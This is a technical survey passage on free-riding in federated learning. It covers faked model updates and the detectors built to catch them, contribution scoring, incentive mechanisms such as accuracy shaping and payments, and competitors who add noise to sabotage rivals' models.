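The easiest way to fake an update is to return the model unchanged. The server can catch this by subtracting the model it sent from the one it got back, which leaves zero for every weight. A participant can avoid that check by sending random numbers instead. Lin and colleagues tested one free-rider who sent small random values alongside 99 honest participants. A common type of anomaly detector rated the free-rider as the most normal of the 100, though a more elaborate detector caught it.

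A free-rider can disguise itself better by imitating the noise in real training. Honest updates are noisy because participants train on random batches of their data, and the noise often fades as the model improves. In experiments by Fraboni and colleagues, the free-rider computes the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the changes in the shared model's weights during the first round, then in round $t$ returns the model plus random noise of size $\sigma t^{-\gamma}$. With $\gamma=1$, the noise in round 10 is a tenth of the noise in round 1.

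In a delta weights attack, also from Lin and colleagues, the free-rider sends the difference between the last two shared models. This difference equals the average of last round's updates multiplied by the server's step size, so it comes from the other participants' real training. Two free-riders who do this send identical updates, which exposes them unless each adds a little noise.

A free-rider can also do a little real work, such as training on 10 records while claiming 1,000. It can also invent the records. Lee, Gong and Kang (2025), in *Deceptive Synthetic Updates*, used ready-made forecasting models to generate artificial brain recordings for a federation that classifies sleep stages. The shared model's performance remained comparable with up to 70% free-riders, but the model failed badly when every participant was one.

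Finally, a participant can work honestly at first and stop later. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) points out that an organisation's budget, priorities or relations with competitors may change during a long collaboration.

### Why the model still learns

Suppose a hospital with no patients joins the three hospitals from the first section, claims 1,000 records (as many as the others have together) and returns the model unchanged in every round. Its copy makes up half of the average, so the model moves half as far towards the honest hospitals' answer of 5 days in each round. Starting from 0, FedSGD comes within 1% of that answer after 7 rounds without the free-rider and 17 rounds with it. If free-riders claim 90% of all records, it takes 90 rounds. The prediction still ends up at 5, because the free-riders don't pull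 it towards any other value.

Fraboni and colleagues proved a general version of this. If $\theta^t$ is the shared model after $t$ rounds with only the honest participants, and $\tilde\theta^t$ is the model when free-riders join them, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde\theta^t-\theta^t\big]\to 0 .$$

The proof assumes that at least one participant is honest and that training would converge without the free-riders. It also assumes that each honest participant's loss is quadratic and that the randomness in its updates is Gaussian, which is only approximately true for neural networks.

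The result also holds when a free-rider adds random noise, but noise of constant size keeps the model from settling. Let $q$ be the free-rider's share of all claimed records and $\varphi$ the standard deviation of its noise. The noise then adds a variance of

$$\frac{q^2\varphi^2}{1-(\varepsilon+q)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is smaller the further honest participants move towards their own best models in each round. In the hospital example, $q=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. If the free-rider adds noise of 1 day, the prediction keeps fluctuating around 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.76 days. A free-rider who wants a good model therefore has a reason to let its noise fade.

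Fraboni and colleagues also conclude that free-riders who return the model unchanged make the result more variable as $q$ grows. This looks wrong, because these free-riders have the same effect as a smaller step size, which dampens the noise in honest updates. In their experiments, the loss had smaller spikes when free-riders were present.

Those experiments combined five honest participants with 1, 5 or 45 free-riders. When the model was trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, its final accuracy stayed within the range seen in 30 runs without free-riders. With 45 free-riders, the loss fell so slowly that training did not converge in the available rounds, but final accuracy was much the same because accuracy levels off early on this task.

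The honest participants bear most of the harm. They carry out the additional rounds of computation and communication, and they lose control over who has the model, which may be valuable where data are scarce. A free-rider with a copy may also extract private information from it. If the server pays participants for their supposed contributions, the free-rider takes some of that money.

A selfish free-rider can also harm itself, because the theorem guarantees only the model that the remaining honest participants would train. Suppose hospital C, with 600 of the 1,000 real records and an average stay of 6 days, trains for two rounds and then returns the model unchanged. The prediction settles at 3.5 days, the average for the other two hospitals, instead of 5, the average for all three. C saves some computing but gets a worse model for its own patients. Free-riding works better for participants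 whose data resemble everyone else's.

### Detecting updates that nobody trained

Robust aggregation rules help little here because they detect updates that lie far from the others. Honest updates can lie closer to their mean than to each other, as in the earlier example with 10,000 weights. If a replayed update lands near that mean, Krum would select it over any honest update.

Lin and colleagues trained a neural network to compress each update into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. A statistical model then flagged updates whose compressed form and reconstruction errors were unusual. This detector missed delta weights when the server used a small step size, so Lin and colleagues also gave the statistical model each update's standard deviation. The improved detector caught a single free-rider among 100 participants, even when the free-rider added noise to its delta weights. With 20 free-riders,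 no threshold separated them cleanly from the honest participants.

Delta weights were easier to detect when participants joined only some of the rounds. The last two models a free-rider had received were then several rounds apart, so the difference between them was too large to pass for one round of training. The detector found all 20 free-riders in that setting.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, examine how the weights change during local training, not just their final values. After each local step, a participant calculates the average size of the changes in the model's second-to-last layer. It then adds one to the counter for each weight that changed by more than this average, and sends the counters to the server along with its update. Honest participants end up with a range of counts. A free-rider who invents the final weights must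 also invent the counts, and the obvious method gives every weight either zero or the maximum.

The server compares these counts between participants and sends suspected free-riders a separate model. In a test with ten participants holding different mixes of CIFAR-10 photographs, one free-rider using delta weights got a model with 84.4% accuracy under plain averaging. With the defence, the free-rider's model had 9.5% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes.

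However, the server adds up the counts from all rounds, so honest work early on can hide later free-riding. In Nakamura's experiment, three of ten participants trained honestly for two rounds and then switched to delta weights. The defence identified them with an F1 score of only about 0.2 on handwritten digits. Participants can also forge more realistic counts by spreading the replayed change over several imaginary local steps and adding a little noise at each one.

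In Nakamura's own method, S2-WEF, the server uses its own copies of the old shared models to calculate the counts that a participant would submit after replaying the difference between them. Each round, it scores participants on how closely their counts resemble this simulated fake and how much they differ from everyone else's. Using only that round's scores, the server checks whether participants fall into two clearly separate groups. If they do, it flags the more unusual group, provided that at least half of its members also exceed a threshold on one of the scores.

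Nakamura tested this with ten participants, one of whom stopped training after two rounds. The average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and attack, and 0.86 in the other. Against the delta-weights attack on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, S2-WEF scored 0.98, the detector from Lin and colleagues scored 0.58, and the method from Chen and colleagues scored 0 even without accumulated counts.

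The false alarms are more troubling. When nobody was free-riding, S2-WEF flagged 8.8% of honest participants per round on census data and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. Over 80 rounds of CIFAR-10 training, the average honest participant would be flagged about eight times. Excluding the flagged updates reduced the shared model's accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.1%, but a federation could not reasonably fine or expel members just for being flagged.

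S2-WEF also doesn't stop anyone from collecting the model, since the server still sends the same model to every participant, including those it has flagged. Nakamura warns that a participant could learn what real counts look like during its honest rounds, then forge them later.

*FRIDA* (2024), short for "Free-Rider Detection using Privacy Attacks", tests whether an update reveals anything about the records it was trained on, since a free-rider's update was not trained on any.

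### Rare data or no data?

A server can estimate how much each participant contributes, instead of looking for fakes, and use this score to set the participant's weight, payment or access. In *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning*, Huang, Talbi and colleagues (2020) describe scores based on participants' own reports, on how much worse the model would be without them, and on how similar participants are to each other. They found a trade-off between how little computation a method needs and how well it exposes malicious participants.

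Like robust aggregation rules, scores based on similarity can penalise honest participants with unusual data. They may rank a hospital that treats a rare disease below a free-rider with a few ordinary records, although losing the hospital would do far more damage.

Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues tested this directly in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026). For each participant's model and each class, their method, CELM, searches for an artificial image that the model assigns to that class as strongly as possible. A model trained on few examples of a class should not produce a strong response. After subtracting a baseline, the server calculates each participant's share of the total response for each class and averages these shares over all classes.

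For example, suppose A and B each have a response of 10 for a common disease, and only C has a response for a rare disease, at 4. A and B each get half of the score for the common disease, and C gets all of the score for the rare one. The final scores are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, even though C's response was weaker. A participant with no response for either disease gets zero.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with five participants. The first two columns of figures show how well the score separates free-riders from honest participants, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column is the share of false alarms, averaged over several thresholds.

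| What the score measures | Separation, free-rider only | Separation, free-rider and rare-data participant | False alarms in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on validation data (CFFL) | 0.76 | 0.67 | 32% |
| Similarity to the average update (CGSV) | 0.96 | 0.08 | 15% |
| Similarity class by class (ShapFed) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 7% |
| Response to each class (CELM) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 11% |

The simple similarity score was a good detector until one participant with rare data joined, after which it nearly always ranked participants the wrong way round. The shared model's accuracy on rare classes was 0% when the server weighted updates by this score, 40% with equal weights and 61% with CELM. As a detector, though, CELM was little better than class-by-class similarity, which raised fewer false alarms in this test.

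CELM computes its scores only during the first 5% of rounds and then freezes them. In a training run of 200 rounds, a participant could work honestly for ten rounds, stop, and keep its score for the other 190. Ukaye and colleagues state that their method does not cover participants who actively try to corrupt the process.

Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, measure how varied an update is. They take the change in the model's last layer, a matrix $M$ with one row per class, and calculate

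$$S=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,$$

where the $p_j$ are the eigenvalues of $MM^\top$, scaled to add up to 1. They describe how much of the update lies in each of several independent directions. An update in a single direction has an entropy of 0, while one spread evenly over ten directions has an entropy of $\ln 10\approx2.3$.

When participants had equal amounts of CIFAR-10 data but different numbers of classes, the correlation between the scores and the accuracy each participant would reach by training alone was 0.95. On FEMNIST, with handwriting from 100 real writers, the correlation was only 0.35, and combining entropy with class-by-class similarity raised it to just 0.40.

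Accuracy alone is also a questionable measure of contribution, because the rare-disease specialist would do badly on a general test. The specialist would get a low entropy score too, since its update is concentrated in a few directions. Random noise spreads almost evenly, so it scores high. For a last layer with 10 classes and 500 inputs, pure noise comes within 1% of the maximum entropy, and a server using entropy alone would give a nearly perfect score to a free-rider that sent only noise.

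### Gaming the score

A participant who knows how the server calculates contributions can design its update to score well. Delta weights, which reuse last round's average update, already do this to some extent. As long as the average changes slowly, last round's will resemble this round's. It also contains something from every class that the honest participants trained on, and it won't noticeably lower accuracy on validation data.

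In *ACE*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) developed an attack on contribution scores that leaves the final model's accuracy intact. They tried six countermeasures and found none adequate. Chen and Li (2026), summarising their paper *Breaking Robustness* (2025), report that disguised updates that add nothing useful can still earn about 15 to 20% of the contribution score under common methods. In a federation of five honest participants who contribute equally, each would earn 20%.

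The scores can also be wrong when nobody is trying to game them. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that changing the aggregation rule can alter the scores significantly, even when the new rule is meant to cope with unreliable or diverse participants. A server that adopts a robust rule to resist poisoning may therefore change who gets paid, although the participants' work has not changed.

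## Why do participants who could contribute hold back?

A participant can also free-ride without faking anything, by gathering less data than it could and relying on the others. The same problem arises with public goods such as street lighting, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. A shared model in the standard design is similar, because one participant's use of it doesn't leave less for the others, and the server sends it to everyone regardless of what they contributed.

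*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of self-driving cars, where gathering data means paying people to drive. If a government requires manufacturers to share their driving data to make the cars safer, each manufacturer can cut back its own driving and use its rivals' data instead, so the cars may end up no safer.

### How much is worth gathering?

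In their model, a participant who gathers $m$ items at a cost of $c$ each has a utility of $a(m)-cm$, where $a(m)$ is the accuracy of the resulting model. Costs and accuracy are in the same units, so $c=0.000001$ means that an item costs as much as a ten-thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy is worth. For the accuracy they use a simplified bound from learning theory,

$$a(m)=a_{\text{opt}}-2\sqrt{k/m},$$

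or zero where this is negative. Here $a_{\text{opt}}$ is the best accuracy that any amount of data could give, and $k$ measures how hard the task is.

Each new item improves accuracy by less than the one before. A participant working alone stops when the gain from one more item no longer covers its cost:

$$\sqrt{k}\,m^{-3/2}=c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m^*=k^{1/3}c^{-2/3}.$$

With $k=1$ and $c=0.000001$, this comes to 10,000 items. If $a_{\text{opt}}$ is 95%, the model reaches 93%.

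Now suppose 100 identical participants pool everything they gather. Each benefits from the total, $M$, but pays only for its own items, so nobody wants to add another item once $M$ reaches 10,000. The group therefore gathers 10,000 items instead of the million its members would have gathered separately, and the shared model is no better than the one each could have trained alone.

The group would benefit from gathering more, because each item improves all 100 participants' models. Their combined utility, $100\,a(M)-cM$, is highest when $100\sqrt{k}\,M^{-3/2}=c$, which gives $M=100^{2/3}\times10{,}000$, or about 215,000 items. Each participant would supply 2,154 of them and get a model with 94.6% accuracy. But any participant who withdrew its items would save 0.00215 in costs and lose only about 0.00002 in accuracy, so the arrangement would not last without a further incentive.

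When costs are identical, the participants could divide the 10,000 items in any way. When one participant has the lowest cost, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that it gathers all the data, a result they call catastrophic free-riding. It gathers as many items as it would have alone, and after that, another item would cost each of the others more than it is worth to them. If one of the 100 has a cost of 0.0000009 instead of 0.000001, it gathers 10,728 items and the other 99 gather none. The most efficient participant ends up with the lowest utility, 0.921 compared with 0.931 for the others.

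The word "catastrophic" fits the effect on the data better than the effect on the participants. Those who stop gathering data save money and lose no accuracy, so they still prefer the federation to working alone. In this example, they miss a possible gain of about one and a half percentage points. That loss may matter more to people outside the federation, such as other road users.

### Projects that nobody can afford alone

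Free-riding does more damage when a task is too much for any one participant to take on alone, and such tasks are one of the main reasons to form a federation. The thresholds printed in the paper for this case appear to be wrong, but the correct ones are easy to derive.

Setting $a(m)=0$ shows that data are useless below a minimum of $m_0=4k/a_{\text{opt}}^2$ items. (The paper has $4a_{\text{opt}}^2/k$, which would make harder tasks need less data.) At $m^*$, the loss of accuracy is $2(kc)^{1/3}$ and the cost is $(kc)^{1/3}$, so a participant working alone has a utility of $a_{\text{opt}}-3(kc)^{1/3}$. This is at least zero only if

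$$c\le\frac{a_{\text{opt}}^3}{27k}.$$

The paper gives the limit as $a_{\text{opt}}^3/3k$, but at that cost its own formula for utility gives a negative number.

If $n$ participants with equal costs can be made to share the burden, each effectively pays $c/n$ for every item in the pool, and the project is worthwhile if $n\ge27ck/a_{\text{opt}}^3$. For example, with $k=10{,}000$, $c=0.00001$ and $a_{\text{opt}}=0.95$, the model needs more than 44,000 items to be of any use. The cost per item is about three times the maximum at which the project is worthwhile for a single participant, but four participants sharing the cost would find it worthwhile.

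If one of those four has a lower cost than the rest, free sharing won't get them to contribute. The others would leave the work to that participant, who would also find it too costly to do alone, so nobody would gather anything. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a problem too costly for one participant stays out of reach under free sharing. There is an exception when several participants have exactly the same cost, because an equal split can then be an equilibrium. In this example, that would take at least 22 participants.

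### A model as good as the contribution earns

Karimireddy and colleagues propose to fix this without payments, through what they call accuracy shaping. The server gives each participant a model whose quality depends on how much that participant contributed:

- Up to $m^*$ items, the participant gets a model only as good as its own data would produce.
- Beyond $m^*$, each extra item earns slightly more accuracy than it costs.
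- Once these rewards reach the accuracy of the model trained on everyone's data, the participant gets that model.

A participant who responds to these rewards keeps contributing until it reaches the top. Everyone therefore receives the full model in equilibrium, and the weaker models serve only as a threat. In the example with 100 participants, each one's contribution solves

$$a_{\text{opt}}-0.02+c\,(m-10{,}000)=a_{\text{opt}}-\frac{2}{\sqrt{100m}},$$

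which gives about 28,800 items.

| Arrangement | Items per participant | Items in total | Accuracy | Utility of each participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 10,000 | 1,000,000, unshared | 93.0% | 0.920 |
| Free sharing, split equally | 100 | 10,000 | 93.0% | 0.930 |
| Joint optimum | 2,154 | 215,000 | 94.6% | 0.944 |
| Accuracy shaping | 28,800 | 2,880,000 | 94.9% | 0.920 |

Accuracy shaping collects more than 13 times as much data as the participants would choose if they acted together. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no mechanism can collect more while leaving everyone at least as well off as they would be alone. They also prove that participants end up no better off than they would be alone, because the burden of collecting the extra data cancels out everything they gain from the better model. In this example, they would even prefer the free-riding that accuracy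 shaping is meant to prevent. The benefit goes to the people who use the finished model. That may suit a government that wants safer cars, but it gives companies little reason to join voluntarily.

The server could use the same threat less aggressively by giving the full model to anyone who supplies 2,154 items and giving everyone else a model based only on their own data. If the others comply, a participant gets a utility of 0.944 from complying and at most 0.920 from refusing, so the joint optimum is an equilibrium. However, the server still has to know everyone's costs to set the right quota.

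Costs are often private. If the server knows only that each participant's cost is either high or low, participants with low costs can pretend to have high ones. To discourage this, the best mechanism in the paper gives participants with high costs a weaker model and may have to let those with low costs keep some of the gains. It also collects less data than it could if the server knew each participant's cost.

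Accuracy shaping has other requirements that are harder to meet in a federation. It assumes that every data item is equally useful, whoever supplies it, and that the server can verify contributions. In the theoretical model, participants hand over their data, but a server that sees only updates would have to rely on reported counts or contribution scores, which participants can game. Withholding the good model until the end would also be hard, because participants need the current shared model in every round.

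Payments can achieve the joint optimum without weakening anyone's model. Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentives in Federated Learning*, adapt a scheme from the economics of public goods. A participant who spends more on data than the average of the others receives a subsidy, and one who spends less pays a tax. If participant $i$ gathers $s_i$ items, it receives

$$p_i=\beta\Big(c_is_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}c_js_j\Big),$$

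where a negative amount is a tax. The payments always add up to zero, so the server needs no money of its own.

With equal costs, the right setting is $\beta=1-1/n$. In the example, the others then refund 99% of what each participant spends on an extra item. Each participant therefore acts as if items cost a hundredth of their real price and keeps gathering until the total reaches 215,000. Everyone bears the same share of the cost, even if some gather more than others.

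The scheme again requires known costs, and its guarantee covers only equilibria in which everyone contributes something. In tests on two image datasets, it raised total welfare by 2 to 4% compared with letting participants choose their contributions without payments. Plain FedAvg did worse than either because it made everyone contribute all their data, including items that cost more than they were worth.

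### When it matters whose data they are

The usefulness of an item of data can depend on which participant it comes from, though we have assumed so far that it doesn't. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, tested this with handwriting samples from two people. They trained classifiers on different mixtures of the two and repeated each test 100 times. For any amount of training data, the model made fewer mistakes on the first person's writing when a larger share of the data came from that person. They found a similar pattern when predicting text from the speeches of Hamlet and Iago.

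In one model, each participant wants the error on its own data to stay below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its payoff is 1 if the shared model meets this target and 0 if not, minus the cost of the records it contributes. Every participant could meet its target alone, so each one looks for the smallest contribution that still meets it.

Suppose there are two kinds of case, A and B. Alice's records are 98% A and 2% B, while Bob's are 2% A and 98% B. Both can tolerate an error of 1%, so each must get even the rarer kind right, and they want to be 96% sure of success. If each contributes one record, the chance that they cover both kinds is just over 96%, so they need only two records between them.

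But if Bob contributes nothing, Alice has to collect 160 records to be 96% sure of finding a B. This is also an equilibrium, because Bob already has what he wants and Alice would miss her target if she collected any less. Heterogeneity makes cooperation far more valuable here than it was for identical participants, but it doesn't ensure that they will cooperate.

Sometimes no set of contributions is stable. Imagine three hospitals in a circle, where one record from any hospital meets its own target and that of the hospital to its left. If only one hospital contributes, the hospital to its right misses its target and has to add a record. That record also serves the first hospital, which can then stop contributing. The third hospital now misses its target and has to add a record, and the process continues around the circle.

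Procaccia and colleagues construct a case like this with three kinds of record. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, found the same pattern in an earlier model, where participants want to meet a target with as little data as possible. Procaccia and colleagues' model does have an equilibrium if participants may choose their contributions at random, but a hospital would struggle to plan its budget that way. Blum and colleagues also showed that a stable arrangement exists if participants can adjust their contributions in arbitrarily small steps and each adjustment has a limited, steady effect on accuracy.

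Alice and Bob could at least agree on the lower-cost equilibrium. In other cases, even the best equilibrium costs more than a coordinated plan would. The ratio between the two costs is called the price of stability, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that it can grow without limit as the tolerated error shrinks.

In the proof, Alice has many kinds of case, and at most one is an exception to the usual rule. Bob occasionally sees a case that would reveal whether an exception exists. He can get that case wrong and still stay within his own error limit, so he never collects data, and Alice has to check every kind of case herself.

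The ratio grows slowly, with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. If records cost the same for both participants and they want 95% confidence, the best equilibrium in this construction becomes twice as expensive as the coordinated plan only when the tolerated error falls to about one in six million. The ratio is unbounded, but the example gives little reason to expect enormous waste at ordinary levels of accuracy.

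Blum and colleagues found a gap that grows faster, with the square root of the number of participants. Suppose a large hospital sees some of every kind of patient, while 100 clinics each specialise in something different. Every participant needs the equivalent of 1,000 of its own records. To each clinic, a hospital record counts as a tenth of one of its own, and a clinic's record counts as a tenth of a hospital record to the hospital, but clinics can't use each other's records.

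The plan that needs the fewest records is for the hospital to supply 10,000, which gives everyone enough. But the clinics' specialised records are also useful to the hospital. If each clinic collects 1,000 records for itself, the hospital gets the equivalent of 10,000 without collecting any. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the hospital contributes nothing and the clinics collect 100,000 records in total, ten times as many as necessary. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (2024) also finds a worst-case gap that grows with a square root when participants differ in both their data and their costs.

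Differences between participants can also prevent waste. In the linear model from the hospital example, Blum and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium needs no more records than the coordinated plan if each participant's own records are worth more to it than everyone else's combined. No participant can then rely entirely on the others. Free-riding is most tempting for a participant whose needs others will meet anyway, such as the large hospital or the identical participants in the first example.

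A participant may also decide not to join. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a federation in which each participant can learn only from those with more data. The participant with the most data gains nothing, so it leaves. The one with the second most then has nobody to learn from and leaves too, and this continues until nobody remains. Few real federations are likely to be this extreme, because even a large hospital can usually learn something from a smaller one with different patients.

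### Planning and paying for contributions

Procaccia and colleagues then consider a central planner who can tell every participant how much to contribute. Even with full information, finding the plan that requires the fewest records is computationally hard. They prove that even checking whether a given number of records is enough for one participant is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case as the number of candidate models grows.

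Each record rules out only some wrong models, so the planner needs a set of records that together rule out all the harmful ones. This resembles set cover, a standard hard problem of finding the fewest groups that together include every member of a population.

A good approximation is much easier to find. For any two candidate models, let $p_i$ be the share of participant $i$'s data on which they disagree. If participant $i$ contributes $m_i$ records, the chance that none of the pooled records can tell the two models apart is $\prod_i(1-p_i)^{m_i}$. Taking logarithms turns a limit on this probability into a linear condition:

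$$\sum_i m_i\ln\frac{1}{1-p_i}\ \ge\ \ln\frac{|\mathcal H|}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidate models. The planner imposes this condition for every pair of models whose disagreement would matter to somebody, then looks for the cheapest contributions that satisfy all of them. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

The condition depends on who supplies each record. If two models disagree only about cases of kind B, one record from Bob counts as much as 194 from Alice.

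The total cost is at most $1+\ln|\mathcal H|/\ln(1/\delta)$ times the minimum. With between 5 and 50 candidate models for recognising handwriting, the program required 1.7 to 4.2 times as much data as the minimum. Practical neural networks have far more possible settings, and the guarantee for infinite sets of models is much weaker.

The planner also needs honest information. Alice might misreport what her records contain so that the program assigns more of the work to Bob. To remove this temptation, Procaccia and colleagues propose a rule called pay-what-you-contribute. The planner pays each participant the exact cost of its records plus a constant $C_i$:

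$$p_i=c_im_i+C_i .$$

The cost and the payment cancel, so Alice's final utility is $1+C_i$ if the model meets her target and $C_i$ if it doesn't. Contributing less no longer saves her anything, and a false report can only increase the risk that the model misses her target. Honest reporting is therefore her best strategy whatever the others do.

This takes money. The planner can recover some of it by making $C_i$ negative, which amounts to charging a fixed membership fee, but because the fee doesn't depend on the participants' reports, it may not match the final bill. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that, for two participants and approximate plans like theirs, this payment rule is essentially the only honest one among rules in which a participant's report affects its payment only by changing the planned contributions. They conclude that a planner who insists on this strong form of honesty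 needs some outside budget or cost sharing.

Customers who buy the finished model could fund rewards for participants. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) design a mechanism that does this in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*. In tests on a hardware prototype, it improved total welfare by up to 352% compared with existing mechanisms.

Pay-what-you-contribute addresses lies about what kind of data a participant has, but not lies about whether it supplied that data. The planner must already know the cost of each record and be able to enforce the plan. If the planner can't check the records, a participant could collect the payment and send invented ones. An honest participant only breaks even on each record, so if the planner slightly underestimated its costs, it would have a reason to hold back again.

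### Do real federations suffer from this?

The direct evidence in these studies comes from simulations. Blum and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten letters with four participants, each of whom wanted at least 70% accuracy on its own data. They then let one randomly chosen participant cut its contribution while the others continued as before. With FedAvg, a participant who used 25% of its data still reached its target in 94% of runs. No participant training alone reached the target with even half of its data.

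Blum and colleagues also tried a method that asks less of participants who have already met their targets. With this method, a participant who cut its contribution to 25% succeeded only 45% of the time, so FedAvg left much more room for free-riding. But the experiment shows only that a participant could have held back safely under FedAvg, not whether it would have, because nobody in the experiment was making a real decision.

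*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) simulates five participants who adjust how much data they contribute in their own interest. Three end up contributing their maximum and two their minimum, even though the algorithm favours the equilibrium with the most data. The result agrees with the theory, but the participants' preferences were built into the simulation.

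Karimireddy and colleagues write that free-riding has been "notoriously hard to regulate and prevent in practice". They cite two works for this, one by Fraboni and colleagues on fake updates and one by Huang, Talbi and colleagues on contribution scores, but neither measures how often organisations hold back data in a working federation.

Cooperation also seems able to succeed. Blum and colleagues mention a collaboration of more than 100 agencies on the biology of schizophrenia, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe data sharing as already common in genomics. If the assumptions of the theorem on catastrophic free-riding held in such projects, only one participant would contribute. Researchers may have other reasons to contribute, such as funding conditions or shared credit, and their data are not interchangeable.

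The costs may also differ from those in the theorem, which is about participants who decide how much new data to gather. A hospital already has its patients' records, so joining a federation mainly requires staff time and computing and carries some privacy risk. Similarly, Gboard learns from text that people type anyway. Free-riding is a more plausible threat where participants must pay for each new item, such as a test drive or an expert label, and expect their competitors to pay instead.

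## Why would a self-interested participant send a false update?

Unlike holding back data, forging an update doesn't save money, so a self-interested participant needs another reason to do it. The two main reasons are that it may compete with the other participants and want their models to be worse than its own, or that its data may differ from theirs and it wants the shared model to fit its own data better.

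### Spoiling a rival's model

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study rivalry with the example of firms that want to attract the same customers with better recommendations. They start with a simple task, in which $N$ participants estimate an unknown average $\mu$. Each sends the mean of its own records, and the server averages these messages and returns the result. If $\theta_i$ is participant $i$'s final estimate, its reward is

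$$R_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert\theta_j-\mu\rVert^2-\lambda_i\lVert\theta_i-\mu\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the average squared error of the participant's rivals, which the participant wants to be large. The second is its own squared error, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much it cares about that error.

A participant can lie by adding random noise with variance $\alpha^2$ to its message. It knows what it added, so it can subtract the noise's contribution from the server's answer and recover the honest average, but its rivals can't. Each message makes up $1/N$ of the average, so the noise adds $\alpha^2/N^2$ to the squared error of any rival who relies on the server's answer.

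Suppose each of ten firms has an estimate with a squared error of 1. If they all report honestly, the average of their estimates has a squared error of 0.1. If one firm adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to its report, its rivals' error rises by 25/100 to 0.35, while its own stays at 0.1 because it can subtract the noise it added.

The rivals can protect themselves by mixing the server's answer with their own estimates. The best mixture gives 22% of the weight to their own estimate and lowers their error to 0.30. But the other 78% comes from the server, so the liar would gain by adding more noise. The average always contains some information, however noisy it gets, so the rivals never benefit from ignoring it completely. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as a result, there is no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies where nobody gains by changing only their own) in which everyone's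 manipulation is finite.

The outcome is less drastic if the noise is limited, perhaps because firms don't want to look suspicious. Every firm then adds as much noise as the limit allows. If the limit equals the standard deviation of honest messages, each of the ten firms ends up with an error of 0.18. With a limit three times as high, the error is 0.53. Both are worse than the error of 0.1 when every firm is honest, but better than the error of 1 that each firm would have alone.

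### Charging for distance from the average

To make honesty worthwhile, Dorner and colleagues charge participants for sending messages far from the average. If $m_i$ is participant $i$'s message and $\bar m$ is the average, participant $i$ owes $C\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert^2$, and the server divides that fee equally among the others. The net payment is

$$p_i=C\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert^2-\frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert m_j-\bar m\rVert^2 .$$

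Adding noise to a message also moves the average by $1/N$ of that noise. The liar's distance from the average therefore contains $(N-1)/N$ of the noise, which adds $C\alpha^2(N-1)^2/N^2$ to its fee. Everyone else's distance contains $1/N$ of the noise, so their fees rise by $C\alpha^2/N^2$ each, and the liar's share of those fees rises by the same amount. On balance, the noise costs the liar

$$C\alpha^2\,\frac{(N-1)^2-1}{N^2}.$$

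The damage to its rivals is worth at most $\alpha^2/N^2$ to the liar, so honesty is the better choice once

$$C>\frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1}.$$

For ten participants, the threshold is 1/80. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 5 gains the liar 0.25. It costs the liar 0.25 if $C$ is at that threshold and 0.5 if $C$ is twice as high. For three participants, the threshold is 1/3. With two, no fee works, because both are always equally far from their average and the payments cancel.

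The same calculation applies to a participant who adds a fixed shift instead of noise, as long as nobody else shifts their message. When everyone is honest, each participant's expected payment is zero. If the others take part honestly, a firm does better by joining than by working alone when $\lambda_i>N/(N-1)^2$. With ten firms, this threshold is about 0.12, so a firm could care eight times as much about its rivals' errors as about its own and still want to join.

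Dorner and colleagues prove a weaker result for training over many rounds. High enough fees can keep noise below any chosen level if the loss is strongly convex and participants fix their noise levels in advance. The model then learns about as fast as it would with honest participants.

The experiments tested the fees on neural networks trained on FEMNIST handwriting and Twitter posts labelled by sentiment. In each of 10,650 steps, three randomly chosen writers sent updates. A third of all writers added noise, and the rest were honest. Without noise, the models reached 86% accuracy on FEMNIST and 68% on Twitter.

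Without fees, noisy participants earned more by adding more noise, but when fees were large enough, they did best by adding almost none. On FEMNIST, at the highest fee shown, 90% of honest participants paid less than 0.006 over the whole run, in units of the model's loss, while strong noise raised the loss by 0.042. Noise did more damage on Twitter, so the fees had to be higher, and 90% of honest participants paid less than 0.034. Fees still removed the incentive to cheat when the median replaced the average, but the median alone didn't, because participants could do as much damage by adding more noise.

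In these simulations, Dorner and colleagues set the noise level themselves and calculated what a participant would have earned with it, rather than letting participants choose how much to cheat. They also defined the reward as the shared model's loss minus payments, so participants gained from making the model worse and got no benefit from its accuracy. This is a harsher test than one with competitors who also need the model themselves.

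### Punishing without money

Participants may be unable or unwilling to pay each other. The server can instead punish them through the answer it returns. Participant $i$ receives

$$\bar m+\sqrt{C}\,\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert\,\epsilon_i,$$

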